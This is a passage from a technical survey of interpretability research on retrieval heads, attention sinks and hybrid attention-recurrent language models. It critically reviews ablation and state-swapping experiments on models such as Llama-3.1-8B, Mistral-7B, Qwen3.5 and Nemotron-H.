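Retrieval heads matter more than random ones here, since the model has to look back at the numbers in the problem and at its own earlier steps. But losing 100 random heads also cut accuracy by more than half, so part of the damage is unrelated to retrieval.

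Wu and colleagues say these heads affect facts but not fluency. This is consistent with the needle test, where the model's wrong answers are good English, but less so with their examples of paraphrasing and question answering. In those examples, masking 100 retrieval heads made the model write near-nonsense about places and creatures that the text never mentioned, while masking 100 random heads left its answers mostly sensible.

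Retrieval heads exist even in models without long-context training. The head scores of a base model correlate at more than 0.8 with those of its fine-tuned versions. The correlation between model families is close to zero, as expected, because heads with the same layer and index in different families have no particular relation to each other.

Masking retrieval heads can help train a model. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a model answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and trained it to prefer the answers it gave without masking. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking the same number of other heads instead raised it only to 47.2.

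The method helped Qwen3-8B less, raising its score from 44.7 to 45.6, while masking random heads raised it to 45.9. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's retrieval scores being less concentrated in a few heads.

### Answers that are not copies

Many questions about a long text have answers that do not appear in it word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, objected that a score based on strict copying can miss heads that help a model to paraphrase or reason. Their own score, QRscore, measures attention while the model reads the question, before it has written anything:

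$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\; \sum_{i \in D^*} a_{t,i}$$

The sum covers the attention from each token $t$ of the question $q$ to each token $i$ of the passages $D^*$ that contain the relevant information. If an average of 12 percent of each question token's attention goes to those passages, the head scores 0.12. Computing the score requires knowing which passages are relevant, but not the answer.

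Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 70 questions about long chat histories. Only 8 of its top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the new heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the heads chosen by the copying score did much less harm. The copying score had therefore missed heads that matter even for copying.

The two scores differ in what they measure and in the data Zhang and colleagues used to find the heads. To separate these effects, they also applied QRscore to the needle test and compared how well 16 heads from each method could find relevant passages by attention alone.

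| Heads | Recall on chat histories | Ranking score on web and document search |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8 | 37.5 |
| All heads in the model | 73.2 | 42.8 |
| Copying score, needle test | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| QRscore, needle test | 83.4 | 46.8 |
| QRscore, chat histories | 85.6 | 47.1 |

The new formula accounted for nearly all of the gain over the copying score on search. On chat histories, about half of the gain came from using more realistic questions.

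QRscore still measures only what a head attends to. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) also takes into account what the head adds to the model's output. In the paper's illustration, a text connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer a question with "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but raises the score of "Yuki" by 1.3. An attention plot would make the first head look more important.

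The LOCOS method uses Elhage and colleagues' formula to calculate how much a head's attention to each position changes the score of the correct answer. It adds up these changes over the needle and subtracts the average total for equally long stretches of the surrounding text. Subtracting this average filters out heads that make the answer more likely wherever they attend.

On questions that require understanding the needle, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 heads ranked by the copying score reduced it to 0.292. Ablating random heads changed it little. Without the LOCOS heads, the model could still recall memorised facts and do simple arithmetic, so the ablation had not disabled it entirely.

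It seems almost circular to select heads that raise the answer's score and then find that removing them makes the answer worse. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated heads that raised the score mainly from text outside the needle. Removing these heads did little harm, even though they had large effects on the score.

The contribution of measuring what heads write is less clear. Gema and colleagues also contrasted the needle with its surroundings using attention weights alone. Ablating 50 heads chosen this way left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, far below the 0.292 for heads chosen by the copying score. The attention and output versions did about equally well on two of the six models, and the attention version found more damaging heads in the largest Gemma model. Comparing the needle with the rest of the text evidently accounts for much of the gain, while measuring what heads write makes the method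 more reliable across models.

### Different heads for different tokens

Averaging scores over hundreds of tests produces one fixed list of heads, but the heads that point at the right token may change within a single answer. In the needle tests by Wu and colleagues, some heads attended to the whole sentence, while others attended only to phrases such as "eating a sandwich". In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each output token separately, using random strings as needles so that no model could have memorised them.

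In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical token, and 238 of the 1,024 met it at least once. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of heads by dividing the number in both by the number in either. The heads active at one token had an overlap of 0.28 with those active at the next, and 0.35 with a fixed list of the 20 best heads.

The second figure, 0.35, overstates the disagreement. Sets of 13 and 20 heads can overlap by at most 0.65 on this measure, and 0.35 means that eight or nine of the 13 active heads were on the fixed list. When Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12, but the maximum for sets of these sizes is 0.13, so nearly all of the active heads were on the longer list. This contradicts their conclusion that the active heads lie largely outside any fixed list. The active heads change from token to token, but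 they come mostly from the top tenth of the model's heads.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads could replace those active at a given token. For every token, they ran the model once, noted which heads pointed at the token it chose, masked those heads and ran it again. The model failed almost every needle test. Masking a fixed set of the same average size did much less damage, but the comparison favours the per-token set, because masking that set always removes every active head while masking a fixed set leaves some in place.

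A second experiment masked the active heads gradually. Other heads responded to the loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, and began to point at the right token. Once at least five heads were masked, these replacements included between four and seven of the fixed top 20. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

A fixed list of heads may often be good enough in practice. One test used five heads to select which parts of a text the model could see when answering questions that required several facts. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.56 with heads chosen anew each time and 0.51 with a fixed set. A smaller Llama model did better with the fixed set, scoring 0.54 against 0.50, and in the other three models the difference was less than 0.02.

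### Checking an attention score by knocking heads out

Some researchers use an even simpler criterion, which is whether a head's attention peaks somewhere in the needle when the model is about to answer. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) uses it to study rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most open models use to represent word order. RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others rotate so slowly that they hardly change over thousands of tokens.

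To check the criterion, Bayram disabled the heads that met it and had each model repeat a random five-character passphrase from a text of up to 4,096 tokens. OLMo-2-7B always succeeded when intact but never without its 87 detected heads. Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded 58 percent of the time without its 58 detected heads. Disabling equal numbers of random heads did not hurt performance in either model.

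For Qwen, the criterion may have missed some important heads, or other heads may have taken over. Bayram compared this criterion with a stricter score that measures attention to the needle while the model writes the passphrase. Of the heads that either method selected, both selected 47 percent in OLMo but only 22 percent in Qwen. Two reasonable definitions of a retrieval head can thus select largely different heads in the same model.

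In Mistral-7B, the simpler criterion picked the wrong heads. Bayram removed the slowest-turning entries from half of the heads selected by that criterion, and the success rate fell by about 20 percentage points. Removing the same entries from other heads in the same layers, intended as a harmless control, lowered it by about 40 points. With heads selected by the stricter score, the success rate fell from 100 percent to zero, and the control had no effect. This was a single run, but someone who relied on the attention peaks alone would have concluded that retrieval in Mistral-7B was spread over many heads.

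### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

Needle tests show what attention heads do when a model has to find something. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, studied heads on ordinary prose instead. The measurements cover all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as it read 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 query positions in all.

About 60 percent of the attention went to sinks, tokens that receive much attention although the heads take little information from them. Oskin excluded these and sorted the remaining attention by where it went.

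| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match, as in an induction head | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

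Reading distant content words therefore accounts for only about 7 percent of all attention when sinks are included, and the two kinds of attention usually associated with copying account for about 2 percent. The exact figures depend on the definitions. Oskin counted as sinks the first 64 positions of every passage, all newlines, and any token that received more than 5 percent of the attention in a passage, so the 60 percent attributed to sinks probably includes some real reading.

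Few heads specialise. The median head gave only 23 percent of its non-sink attention weight to its most common use. A plot of a head's attention on one sentence is therefore a poor guide to what that head does on other text.

The census also tested which attention helps predict the next token. Oskin looked for heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicted that the token which followed it there would follow again. If the model has just read "the", for example, the prediction is the word that came after the earlier "the" the heads attend to. Oskin compared these predictions with the token that Mistral-7B rated most likely, and measured the improvement over a simple forecaster based on word counts.

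Oskin chose the 16 heads that did this best on two of the novels and tested them on the other two, then swapped the pairs and repeated the process. Thirteen of the 16 were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

| How the rule chose the earlier occurrence | Gain over the word-count forecaster, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 16 heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| The best of four rules based on the text alone | up to 0.96 |
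| The most recent occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |

One of the text rules chose the occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens matching the recent text. It picked the same occurrence as the heads 44 percent of the time in one direction of the test and 51 percent in the other, so this simple account of copying describes about half of the heads' choices.

In about a tenth of cases, the heads led to the right prediction and the longest-match rule did not. In these cases, the heads usually attended to an earlier occurrence of the current token that was not the most recent one, and almost 80 percent of the time the token before that occurrence differed from the token before the current one. For example, in *Great Expectations*, the heads completed "said the" from a phrase hundreds of tokens earlier about telling something to the sergeant. The earlier passage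 was often from the same scene or about the same person.

These heads may recognise scenes, but the way the cases were selected could also explain the result. Selecting cases where the longest-match rule fails also selects places that share few words with the current text, and Oskin did not measure how common such places are among all the candidates. The census also did not remove any heads, so it shows that their attention predicts the model's output but not that the heads produce it.

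Tokens that followed longer matches received more attention. A token after a one-token match received 1.7 times the head's average attention for the same distance, and a token after a two-token match received 3.8 times the average. In one head, the figures were 21 and 176. This agrees with the copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, where transformers appeared to search for the last few tokens.

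Over longer distances, the model needed the question to share words with the passage. Oskin planted an item in a long text together with three similar ones. When the question used the item's own name, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten, even with the item 32,000 tokens back. When the question only described the item, the model did equally well at 1,000 tokens but almost never answered correctly at 32,000. It could not find a distant passage about "the cat" when the question asked about "the pet".

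Accuracy also depended on when the model could see the planted passage. The model answered correctly if the passage was visible when it read the item's name in the question, but was right only about half the time if the passage stayed hidden until just before the answer. This may explain why QRscore, which measures attention during the question, finds heads that the copying score misses.

### How a head reads nothing

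Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches its query. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in most layers the spare weight goes to the first few tokens. Every later position can attend to those tokens, so models can easily learn to put unneeded attention there.

The meaning of these tokens hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book and let it attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 instead, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60.

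Losing the sink does such damage because the attention it received moves to irrelevant tokens, in many heads at once. Suppose that in one head the first token scores 6 and 100 other tokens score 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the first token gets 80 percent of the attention and the others share 20 percent. The value vector at a sink is usually short, so the head writes roughly a fifth of the average of the other values. If we remove the first token, the other 100 share all of the attention, and the head writes five times as much of that average.

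The census supports this account. In the two layers where Oskin tried it, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens harmed predictions more than switching the head off, because the sink weight had been limiting the head's output.

Attention sinks usually reduce a head's output without turning it off. The median head put at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks at only 3.8 percent of positions, though a quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6 percent.

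A model can also have a sink built into its softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every attention head, which lets the head pay no attention to any token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) gives the extra term as $e^s$, where $s$ is a learned number, so the weights are

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

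With $s = 3$ and ten tokens that score 0, the extra term takes two thirds of the weight, as the sentinel would. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that gpt-oss discards this share and does not rescale the rest, so the head's output shrinks to a third of its usual size.

A model with the learned term may still need the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the extra term in gpt-oss has no value vector, so a head cannot use it to add a constant signal to the hidden state. The paper suggests the model still uses the first token for this. In an earlier experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a small model trained with a fixed extra term of 1 in the denominator still depended on its first tokens.

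### A sink is not a sentinel

The attention formula in gpt-oss looks almost the same as the sentinel formula in the 2016 pointer model. Both add an entry to the softmax that belongs to no word and takes weight when the words match poorly, but they differ in what happens to that weight.

| | Sentinel | First token as a sink | Learned term in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets its score | The query and a learned vector | The query and the first token's key | One learned number per head |
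| Where its weight goes | To the vocabulary distribution | To a value vector that is usually short | Nowhere |
| Effect of a weight of 0.9 | The vocabulary distribution supplies 90 percent of the prediction | The head passes on a tenth of what it read elsewhere | The head's output shrinks to a tenth |

Weight on the sentinel goes to the vocabulary softmax, so if the sentinel takes 0.9, copying can contribute at most 0.1 to the prediction. If a sink takes 0.9 in one head of gpt-oss-120b, that head contributes less, but some of the model's 2,303 other heads may be copying the same name at the same time. Even if every head in the last layer contributed little, the hidden state could already contain the name because an earlier layer had retrieved it.

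The learned sink in Godey and Artzi's copying component works like a sentinel in that it returns its weight to the vocabulary distribution. The name "sink" alone therefore does not identify which kind a model has.

Like the sentinel, the learned term loses weight as the number of poorly matching tokens grows. With $s = 3$, it gets only 0.02 percent of the weight when 100,000 tokens each score 0. It would get half the weight if those tokens each scored about −8.5. A head that outputs almost nothing on a short text may therefore start to output noise on a longer one, unless its scores for irrelevant tokens are low enough.

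Plots often leave out attention sinks because their large weights would make the others hard to see. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95, "Yellen" 0.04 and all other tokens together 0.01. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives "Yellen" 80 percent of the attention. "Yellen" then looks like the source of the prediction, although the head is passing on very little. In the pointer sentinel model, the gate would show how little the pointer contributes. A transformer head has no gate, so its plot needs to include the sink's weight.

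## Models that mix attention with a recurrent state

The models in the previous section have attention in every layer, which takes a lot of memory on long texts. A transformer stores the key and value of every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step, and the cache grows with the text. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024), in *Jamba*, put the cache of Mistral-7B at 32 gigabytes for 256,000 tokens.

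Hybrid models save memory by replacing much of the attention with recurrent layers, whose state stays the same size however long the text is. Jamba uses attention in 4 of its 32 layers, and its cache for the same text takes 4 gigabytes. Qwen lists 64 layers for its Qwen3.5-27B, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. In IBM's Granite 4.0, the ratio is nine to one, according to The Decoder's *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory*. Falcon-H1 instead runs attention and a recurrent component side by side in each layer and adds their outputs, according to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

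The recurrent layers in most of these models store information in a matrix. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the formulas for Mamba-2, the type in Granite 4.0. With queries, keys and values named as in attention, they are

$$m_t = \alpha_t m_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad y_t = m_t^\top q_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} \alpha_r\Big)(q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

Each token adds its value $v_t$ to the matrix under its key $k_t$, and the factor $\alpha_t$ makes older entries fade. The output $y_t$ is a weighted sum of the stored values, as in soft attention, but without a softmax to concentrate the weights on one position. If the query matches one key with a strength of 1 and another with 0.3, the layer returns the first value plus 0.3 times the second. Keys in Qwen3.5's recurrent layers have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can be mutually orthogonal,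 and a text of thousands of tokens will mix some values.

Like the pointer sentinel model, a hybrid can take a name from either a stored position or a recurrent state. But it has no gate to weigh the two sources, and in most hybrids the attention and recurrent layers alternate, so each kind processes the other's output.

Lieber and colleagues published one picture of attention in a hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model reads several film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative" and has to label a new one. The picture shows one head attending from the final colon to the earlier labels. They found 12 such heads and call the picture anecdotal evidence of copying. On this task, the hybrid scored 90.9, an ordinary transformer 84.1, and a purely recurrent model of the same size 48.8. The recurrent model often failed because it answered "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of using a label.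 Attention to the labels probably helped the hybrid, but they did not test this by disabling the heads.

### Removing the attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in Jamba-Mini 1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. They used the needle test about the sandwich in Dolores Park, with texts of up to 4,096 tokens. When they switched off all attention while the models wrote their answers, every model scored 0 percent. Giving the models the text and question twice did not help.

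Michalak and Abreu kept the attention heads whose weights were most concentrated and switched off the rest. With about 15 percent of its heads, five out of every 32, Jamba still found the needle almost every time. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, fell by six points, compared with about 42 when it had no attention at all. On a simpler set of language tests, removing all attention lowered the score by only 6.6 points, so the ablation had not broken the model altogether.

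Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, with no contribution from the recurrent layers. There is strong evidence that their models need attention for retrieval. However, removing attention does not show that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, because a lookup that needs both kinds of layer would also fail without attention.

Michalak and Abreu also changed the attention weights. When they let RecurrentGemma-2B attend only to the needle while it wrote, it scored 85.7 percent. When they also replaced the weights on the needle's tokens with their average, the score fell to 3.7 percent. The total attention on the needle was the same in both cases, so a plot showing that the model attends to the right sentence isn't enough to explain the answer. At the start of the answer, the original weights had a large peak on the token that the model had to predict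 next. Averaging removes that peak and blends the values of the needle's tokens, much as soft attention blended January and March into "February". Michalak and Abreu suspect that the peak moves along the needle as the model writes, but they did not check.

A more selective ablation gave a similar result. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, another hybrid, and left all the recurrent layers intact. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at 70 percent.

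The word that such heads retrieve may not be the one they attend to. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a list with the entry "scallops:50" followed by a line break. One head gathers "scallops" and "50" into the hidden state at the line break. A second head attends mainly to the line breaks, finds the one that matches the question and extracts the 50. A plot of the second head's attention would therefore highlight a line break, not "50". If a recurrent layer did the gathering, no attention plot would show that step.

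### Keeping only the cache or only the state

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory without removing any layers. They ran a hybrid model over a context and saved its key-value cache and recurrent states. They then asked it a question with both memories, only the cache, or only the states available. All layers processed the question as usual, so the test measures what each memory carried over from the context.

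The four tasks were to look up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, name the item at a given position in a short list, answer in a language requested in the context, and keep up a persona such as a pirate. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

| | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
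| Position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Retrieval worked only with the cache, while language and persona depended mostly on the recurrent state. With the state alone, none of the nine hybrids got more than 2 percent of answers right on either retrieval task.

The result for language is more surprising, because the cache contains the instruction. After "Answer only in French" and an English greeting, a model with only the cache replied in English. When Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to name the requested language, it gave the English name 90 percent of the time with only the cache, but used the requested language in only 5 percent of its replies. A model can evidently attend to an instruction and report it correctly without following it. With only the state, Qwen3.5-9B named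 the language in that language 95 percent of the time, for example "Français".

The division is less clear in some larger models. Falcon-H1-7B kept its persona slightly better with the cache than with the state (29 percent against 25), and the gap was wider in Falcon-H1-34B (33 percent against 18). Falcon-H1-34B also kept to the requested language in 25 percent of cases with the cache alone and in only 41 percent with the state alone.

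An implementation error could easily produce the zeros for retrieval, because many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input has more than one token. The output is then the same as it would be without the context, so an ignored state looks like an empty one. In one model, Afendulev and colleagues found that restoring the state did not change the output scores at all. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the largest change was 12.1. They ran this check on every model, so the zeros are probably real.

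Retrieval from the state failed even with very short lists and dictionaries, so limited capacity does not explain these failures either. Recurrent layers can also learn to look things up. *Towards Universality* (2024) traced how a purely recurrent Mamba model continues a repeated sequence. The model stores neighbouring tokens together in its state, then uses later tokens to look up what came next. Hybrids may not learn to do this as well because attention already does it.

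Afendulev and colleagues also caution that some of the failures could come from a mismatch with training rather than from missing information. A hybrid model normally updates both its attention cache and its recurrent state at every token, so it was never trained with a full cache and an empty state.

### Swapping states between two prompts

To reduce the problem, they combined memories from two complete contexts. Suppose one context gives "copper" as the value for "river" and includes an instruction to answer in French, while the other gives "silver" and includes an instruction to answer in German. The model receives the cache from the first context and the recurrent states from the second, followed by a question about the value for "river". If the cache supplies the value and the recurrent states supply the language, the model should answer "copper" in a German sentence.

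Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B did this in every case, Falcon-H1-3B in 99 percent of cases, Falcon-H1-7B in 87 to 89 percent, and Falcon-H1-34B in about 71 percent. All the errors from these last two models were in the language rather than the value.

The model could now have produced each memory, although it would never have produced the two together. The swap also suggests that the mismatch mattered in the earlier test. Falcon-H1-3B found only 64 percent of the dictionary values with an empty state, but practically all of them with a state from another context. That state held the wrong value, so it could not have supplied the answer. It probably just put the model back into a normal condition. The two tests used different dictionaries, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

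However, the swap makes the two memories supply conflicting values. The cache always contains a value for the word, so the state's value could have had some influence without ever determining the answer. Detecting that influence would require measuring probabilities as well as final answers.

Afendulev and colleagues then tested what the state does keep. They borrowed a test from psychology in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and later often remember seeing "sleep", which was not there. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B classified related but missing words like "sleep" as present in 87 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for unrelated missing words and 98 percent for words that were in the list. With only the cache, it never classified a missing word as present, but it failed to recognise 29 percent of the words that were. The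 state seems to hold mainly the subject of the list, much as the LSTMs of 2018 kept the rough topic of distant text.

They also used lists with words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked whether "sunlight" was in the list. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes to such compounds in 32 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent when the list contained only the first half and 5 percent when it contained only the second. They take this as evidence that the state keeps parts of words but loses information about which parts belong together.

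Neither effect holds in every model. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate for words like "sleep" was 29 percent with either memory, and the model accepted compounds about as often when only one half was in the list. Falcon-H1-7B said yes to more than half of the unrelated words when it had only the cache. The tests on smaller Qwen models are the best support for the claim about topics.

### Recurrent layers that write the query

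In all of these tests the recurrent layers still processed the question, and retrieval depends on that. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks of three recurrent layers, with an attention layer after each block.

They first stopped the model after each layer in turn and read a prediction from what it had computed so far. The predictions were no better than guessing until layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader, where normalised accuracy jumped from 0 to 0.67.

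Next they took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about "banana" and one about "ginger". While the model processed the second prompt, they replaced the output of one recurrent block at the final token with the output from the first prompt. Replacing the output of the block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, made the model give the value for "banana" instead of "ginger" in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt. Replacing the output of any other single block never changed the answer.

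The block influences the reader's attention mainly by changing the reader's query, rather than the keys of the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The reader gave most weight to the right entry in only about half of the prompts when they replaced the query, but in all of them when they replaced the keys.

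The information about which key to look up comes from the block's recurrent state. When only the states of the three layers were copied from the "banana" prompt, just before the final token, the model answered the "banana" question in 99 percent of cases. Copying the block's input at the final token instead had no effect. The pointer sentinel model's query also came from a recurrent state, the LSTM's hidden state.

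Other hybrids seem to perform much the same computation. When Zeng and colleagues removed the two corresponding blocks from a Granite 4.0 model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy rose to 94 percent when they put the block from Qwen3.5-9B in both places, using linear maps to translate between the two models' hidden states. It reached only 18 percent when they silenced the recurrent parts of that block. The reverse transfer raised accuracy less, from 35 to 46 percent, in a version of the Qwen model cut off after its reader.

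### When later layers compensate

Removing this block left accuracy at 1.00, which is surprising given how completely the block steers the answer. The removal did disrupt the reader, whose attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

Two later attention layers, 23 and 27, still found the entry. The recurrent blocks before them also carry information about the question, but in a weaker form. Normally all three attention layers use the stronger signal from layers 16 to 18. The right answer's lead over an alternative in the model's scores fell from 23.8 to 11.6, but 11.6 still means odds of about 100,000 to 1, so accuracy was too coarse to show the loss. Backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for an ablation in a similar way.

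In the Granite model, which has two readers, Zeng and colleagues also transplanted the output of only the first of the two blocks. This produced the opposite mismatch between attention and answer.

| | Attention of the first reader | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, intact | 0.83 on the right entry | Right in 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, block removed | 0.06 on the right entry | Right in 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, block output from another prompt | 0.78 on the other prompt's entry | The other prompt's value in 99% |
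| Granite 4.0 (7B), first block output from another prompt | 0.80 on the other prompt's entry | The other prompt's value in 3% |

The first and third rows fit the usual interpretation of an attention plot, that the dark entry is the source of the answer. In the second row, a plot of layer 19 would suggest that the model ignored the dictionary entry, although other layers had read it. In the fourth row, the plot would show the first reader attending to the wrong entry, but the model still gave the right answer because the second reader used its own query.

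A single layer's attention in a hybrid is therefore evidence of what that layer read, but not of what the answer depended on. Even in the intact Qwen model, layer 19 attends to the right entry and contributes to the answer, but the answer would have been the same without that attention. In a pointer mechanism, reducing the attention weight on the entry would also have reduced the probability of copying it.

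Plotting every attention layer is easier in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5-9B, which has only eight, than in a transformer with attention in every layer. Plotting all eight together would show that layers 23 and 27 also attend to the entry, but not which of the three layers could be removed without changing the answer.

How well a model compensates varies widely. With another prompt format, removing the same block from Qwen3.5-9B reduced accuracy to 0.76. Removing the corresponding block left accuracy at 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at 0.00 in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model. Larger models have several such blocks, which steer different attention layers. Removing all of them did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, but it reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, to 0.34.

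A large ablation effect can also be misleading. Removing the first recurrent block of Qwen3.5-9B lowered accuracy to 0.01, but accuracy returned to 1.00 when Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a simple linear map that handles each token separately. For this task, later layers need the first block only to pass on each token's identity in a form they can use, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the block does the retrieving.

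### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Kale and colleagues studied questions that require two lookups. For example, in a story where the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to answer where the ball is. It first has to find "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then use that name to find "garden".

To see which layers do this, they copied the hidden state at the final token from one story into another in which Alice is somewhere else. The model should then favour Alice's place in the second story if the state contains her name, or her place in the first if it already contains the answer. (The actual prompts used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of names and places.) In all twelve models they tested, the largest step from the name to the answer occurred across a layer with attention. In Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA hybrid with only four attention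 layers, those layers accounted for 95 percent of the change.

So far this agrees with Zeng and colleagues. Recurrent layers carry the name to the attention layer, which finds what belongs to that name. In many hybrids, however, a few recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues tested whether these later layers can look up an answer in their own memory.

They ran a model on the story in which Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall. At the final token, they replaced the memories of the last recurrent layers with memories from another prompt, in which Alice and Bob were swapped. As a control, they did the same with memories from a prompt in which everyone was in the original place. Both of these prompts asked about Carol's cup, so the answer to both was "hall". If the last layers look up Alice in their memory, memories from the prompt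 with Alice and Bob swapped should make "kitchen" more likely relative to both "garden" and "hall".

This happened in four of the seven hybrids they tested. The exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 in Nemotron-H-8B, about 1.7 in Granite 4.0 H-Small, about 1.5 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and about 1.3 in Nemotron 3 Nano. When they exchanged two places irrelevant to the question, the factor in Nemotron-H-8B was only 1.06. They also reordered the facts so that Alice's new place was on a different line from her old one. The answer still followed the name more than the line, which indicates that the layers find the fact by its key.

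The contribution to the final answer is usually small. If attention puts "garden" ahead of "kitchen" by 20 to 1, a factor of 2.7 reduces the lead to about 7 to 1, and the model still answers "garden". Kale and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the last attention layer's update at the final token. The share of stories in which the place from the exchanged memory was the top answer then rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron 3 Nano. In normal operation, replacing the outputs of Nemotron-H-8B's last five recurrent layers with averages lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, while the same replacement in five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6.

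It is not clear why only some hybrids do this. The effect did not appear in Nemotron-H-47B or Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, although NVIDIA derived the 9-billion-parameter version from the 12-billion-parameter one. In Nemotron-H-8B, the effect almost disappeared when room numbers replaced the places, even when each number was a single token.

These results contradict the claim that only attention retrieves, but most of the evidence for that claim still holds. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models were RecurrentGemma models, and Kale and colleagues also found no retrieval from memory in RecurrentGemma. Its recurrent state is a vector that the model updates entry by entry, without keys that a query could match. Michalak and Abreu measured whether a model wrote out the needle, which would miss a change in odds that leaves the top answer the same. They also switched off all attention, so the last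 recurrent layers may not have received a usable query.

The zeros that Afendulev and colleagues found are compatible with the new result for a similar reason. Qwen3.5 ends with an attention layer and Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer, so neither model has a recurrent layer after its last attention layer. Together, the two studies and the ablations indicate that attention does most of the exact retrieval in every hybrid examined so far, and that in some of them the recurrent layers add a weaker lookup.

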